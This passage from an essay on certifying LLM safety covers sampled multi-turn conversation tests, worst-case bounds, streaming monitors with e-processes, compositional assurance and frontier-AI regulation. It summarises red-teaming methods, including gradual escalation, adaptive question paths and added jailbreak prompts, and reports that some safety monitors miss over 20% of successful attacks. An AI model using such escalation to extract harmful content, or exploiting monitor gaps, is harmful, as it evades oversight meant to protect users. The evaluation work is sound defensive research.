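*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses the term "conversational risk accumulation" for harm that builds up over turns that are each acceptable alone. Risk also depends on the surrounding software. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. They list evaluating stateful and multi-agent systems among the field's open problems.

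Larger units cover more failures but provide fewer trials. If all million answers in the example had been harmless, the 3/n rule would give upper limits on the failure rate of 3 in a million per call, 3 in 100,000 per conversation and 3 in 10,000 per account. The whole deployment is a single trial, so counting failures before release can't put a useful limit on its risk.

### Certifying conversations by sampling

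In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimate risk per conversation. They define a probability distribution over sequences of questions, put sampled sequences to the model, and have another model judge whether any answer reveals the harmful information. They then use the share of harmful conversations to compute a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability that a new conversation from the same distribution turns harmful.

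The method requires whole conversations, rather than individual calls, to be independent draws, so the questions and answers within a conversation can depend on one another in any way.

Their main test covered 68 harmful goals, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote 100 related but less harmful questions. Wang and colleagues linked questions with similar meanings, leaving out near-duplicates, and drew conversations in four ways:

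- Random: any questions in any order, each with a 20% chance of an added jailbreak prompt.
- Path: each question is linked to the one before it.
- Path to target: the same, but the last question must be close to the harmful goal.
- Adaptive: the next question tends to be closer to the goal after an answer and further from it after a refusal.

They drew 50 conversations per goal and distribution. The table gives the 95% intervals for cybercrime, as medians over the 40 goals.

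| Model | Random | Path | Path to target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

These models are now more than a year old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower limit was more than five points above the harmful rate for single questions in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and distribution. Some of that gap exists because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. However, Wang and colleagues also found that models often refused a harmful question when it was sent alone but answered it after other questions,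 even unrelated ones.

Each certificate holds only for the distribution that produced it. For the same goals and questions, Claude Sonnet 4's lower limit was 3% when the questions were chosen at random and 20% when they followed paths that ended near the target. Both figures are correct, but neither predicts what real users will do.

An attacker chooses conversations rather than drawing them at random. With 100 questions, there are about nine billion ordered sequences of five different questions. If all are equally likely and the certificate puts the harmful share below 7%, more than 600 million sequences could still be harmful, and an attacker needs to find only one.

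Testing fifty conversations also can't certify much safety. Even if none turns harmful, the upper limit on the probability of a harmful conversation is 7%. The lower limit is zero, as it is after any clean sample. To get a better lower limit for single prompts, Nazeri and colleagues steer the model towards harmful outputs.

Other work makes the distribution easier to specify or the result for each prompt more exact. *Lumos* (2025) describes a programming language for defining distributions of prompts and of multi-turn conversations. *BEAVER* (2025) computes firm bounds for each prompt, so only the choice of prompts is random. Using 300 prompts per task, it certifies with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models.

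### Certifying the worst conversation

A bound on the worst case would avoid the choice of distribution. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, define the safety of a k-turn conversation as the probability that every turn stays safe against the best possible attacker, who reads each answer before writing the next message. If the model stays safe with probability at least p from every safe state of the conversation, whatever the attacker does, then

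probability that all k turns are safe ≥ p^k

The turns needn't be independent, because p already allows for the worst earlier conversation. But the bound falls as quickly as the chance of getting through a series of independent calls with no failures. With p = 95%, it is only 60% for ten turns.

Liu and colleagues try to improve on this with a condition they call safety persistence. It requires that, from every safe state, the next turn has probability at least β of being safe and keeping a set fraction of the distance to the unsafe region. They then replace p^k with β^k and describe this as an improvement when β is larger than p. But β can't be larger than the true worst-case probability, because every turn that meets the condition is also a safe turn, so the change can help only when p was an underestimate. They also prove that no better general bound than p^k exists without extra assumptions,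 since p^k is exact for a system whose turns are independent.

The formal guarantee covers only attackers who change a few characters of a reference message, up to five in the main experiments. Gradual escalation involves entirely different messages, so the certificate doesn't apply to it. Liu and colleagues tested such attacks on six models, and the share of conversations that stayed safe was 19 to 30 percentage points above the lower bound, which is mildly encouraging. In the experiments they also estimated the probabilities from samples, which can miss the worst state.

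### Watching a system after release

Since a deployment is a single trial, developers have to gather evidence while it runs. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that auditors should treat auditing as a statistical problem and continuously estimate the risk that a system breaks a stated limit. Results from before release go out of date because users change their behaviour in response to a system and find uses that nobody tested.

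Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for this because they assume the data is examined only once. Suppose a developer tests whether the harmful rate differs from 1%, using a 5% significance level. Testing once gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, but testing ten times at even intervals as the data grows raises the chance to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who never stops testing is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

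The remedy is to keep a score that works like a gambler's money. Suppose the developer wants an alarm if the harmful rate rises from 1% to 2%. The score starts at 1. Each harmful answer multiplies it by 2, and each harmless one by 98/99. These factors compare how probable the outcome is at a rate of 2% with how probable it is at 1%. If the rate is still 1%, the average factor is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 98/99 = 1

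so the score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer looks and however long the service runs. If the rate is really 2%, the score reaches 20 after a little over 800 answers on average. Statisticians call such a score an e-process.

The guarantee requires that the chance of a harmful answer is at most 1% at every call, given everything before it. Misuse often comes in bursts. If one attacker gets five harmful answers in a row, the score can jump from 1 to 32 and set off the alarm, even if the average rate over the year is below 1%. The developer may want to know about the burst, but it isn't evidence that the overall rate has risen. To measure how many users receive harmful answers, each account should count as one trial.

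A developer who is unsure which unit to use can use several at once. According to *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), the average of such measures of evidence is still valid even when they depend on one another, and it needs no correction for multiple tests. An alarm then means that at least one of the limits has probably failed, but it doesn't show which one.

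Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to testers who choose each case after seeing earlier results. This is legitimate because the tester places each bet before the answer is scored. They test both the claim that the model meets a performance threshold for every sufficiently large group of inputs and the opposing claim that the tester's strategy will eventually find a group where the model fails. Their procedure sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. But rejecting the second claim shows only that this tester's strategy failed, which is good evidence about the model only if the tester is skilled enough to find a weakness when one exists.

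All these methods require knowing which answers were harmful, but the true outcome may arrive much later than the answer. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses confidence sequences, which are ranges for an unknown rate that stay valid throughout continuous monitoring. They prevent the errors that come from checking the data repeatedly, but they can't supply outcomes that nobody has recorded yet.

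A service can also raise an alarm during a conversation. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a classifier scores the conversation after each turn, and the alarm goes off the first time the score falls below a threshold. The method sets the threshold using past safe conversations. Each of these counts as a false alarm if its score would have fallen below the threshold at any turn, so the calculation accounts for the repeated checks. With 999 safe conversations and a target of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. The false-alarm rate for new safe conversations is then at most 5% on average.

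This works only if new conversations come from the same distribution as the old ones. Even then, a 5% false-alarm rate would interrupt 50,000 of every million safe conversations. Controlling false alarms also doesn't ensure that the monitor catches harm. In conversations where people tried to make a model misbehave, it detected fewer than 80% of the successful attempts because the underlying classifier was too weak.

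### Promises that depend on other parts

Retesting a whole system after every change takes a lot of work, so engineers would rather verify each part once and deduce what the combination will do. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that each part meets its guarantee provided its surroundings meet stated assumptions, and then show that the other parts do meet those assumptions.

Suppose two agents, A and B, exchange messages that must never contain customers' names. Engineers establish that each agent sends no names if it has received none. Neither agent has received anything before the first message, so that message contains no names. The reply therefore contains none either, and the same reasoning applies to every later message.

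The argument depends on the order in time. Without it, the promises would be only "A's messages are clean if B's are" and "B's messages are clean if A's are", and both would hold even if every message contained a name. The argument also fails if B can read names from a shared file, because the promises don't cover that route.

Routes like that explain why aviation regulators have been reluctant to approve parts separately. Rushby's *Composing Safe Systems* (2011) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes and engines, because safety failures generally come from unexpected interactions between components. His slides *Compositional Certification* add propellers to the list and mention some weak mechanisms for reusable software. Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2001) gives the example of Concorde's tires. They normally interact with the rest of the aircraft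 mechanically and thermally, but a disintegrating tire can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. The same tire might not pose this danger on another aircraft, so nobody can establish its safety by examining the tire alone.

Rushby thinks separate certification could still work for software that shares a computer, such as an engine controller and the controller for the thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft. It would need three things:

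- Partitioning. Hardware and system software must ensure that a failed program can affect others only through the data it sends or by doing its job wrongly. A program can't enforce this on itself, since it may be the one that failed.
- Promises for abnormal conditions. The thrust reverser may normally use the engine controller's data, but it must do something safe if the data stop or become corrupt.
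- Controlled failure. If one program falls back to a weaker promise, the others may fall back to the same level but no further. Otherwise one fault could set off a chain of worse ones.

Engineers also have to discover what each part assumes, which can be difficult even for a simple design. Rushby's 2011 paper analyses a pair of identical processors that receive the same input and shut down if their results differ. An automated search found a failure in which both processors work correctly but receive two different wrong inputs that happen to give the same result. The problem goes away if each processor reports its input along with its result.

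For language models, the most useful components may be those that assume nothing about the others. Rushby notes that some systems stay safe even if another component behaves maliciously. A correctly applied spending cap, for example, limits spending whatever the model does. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore argue that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". This works where the limit can be written and enforced in software. It helps less with a chatbot's answers, because their harm depends on what people do with them.

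### Carrying safety claims through a pipeline

Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes to automate some of this reasoning during development. Each dataset or model would carry machine-readable claims, such as a measured accuracy, with links to the evidence and a digital fingerprint of the exact version tested. When developers combine components, rules would calculate the claims for the result, and software would block a release if those claims don't meet a policy.

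The case study is a single worked example of a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate, and developers add 2,000 rated 80%. The rule takes the weighted average, 92%. That figure is right for a document picked at random, but if most users ask about topics in the new documents, they will see accuracy closer to 80%.

A rule for combining models has a similar weakness. If two models withstand 80% and 60% of attacks, Zhao suggests using the lower figure as a conservative estimate for the pair. But if the pair succeeds only when both models do, it could withstand as few as 40% of attacks, because the first model's failures could all fall on attacks that the second withstands.

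In the example, live monitoring raises an alert if the error rate in a sample of 1,000 answers reaches 3%. If the true rate is 2%, about one sample in fifty would reach 3% by chance, so daily samples would produce a false alarm about every seven weeks. This is another instance of the problem of repeated looking.

Zhao presents the case as an illustration, not as proof that the framework works in general. The framework provides a way to record and update claims, but the designer has to supply the rules for combining them, and the combined claim is only as sound as those rules.

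### What laws and developers' frameworks evaluate

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI mainly at the level of the model. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to conduct "adversarial testing of the model" and to report serious incidents. They must also assess risks that stem from the model's use, a duty broad enough to cover risks from combined answers. But the article doesn't specify how many attempts a test should allow, or whether testers should combine answers from several conversations or accounts. The code of practice for these models, published in 2025, adds monitoring after release.

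OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with that code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It builds on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which concerns "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm", including biological and chemical ones. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly sets critical capability levels.

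A capability is closer to a task than to a single call. A tester checking whether a model can help someone make a weapon can send as many requests as the work needs and assess the combined answers. But the word "capability" doesn't specify how many accounts or other models that person may use. A capability test also doesn't measure how often a deployed service's safeguards fail across all its users.

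Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, provides for Risk Reports and their external review. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees its mission, has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. Also in April, Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Retention limits any check that spans several calls, because a monitor can combine only the requests that the provider has kept.
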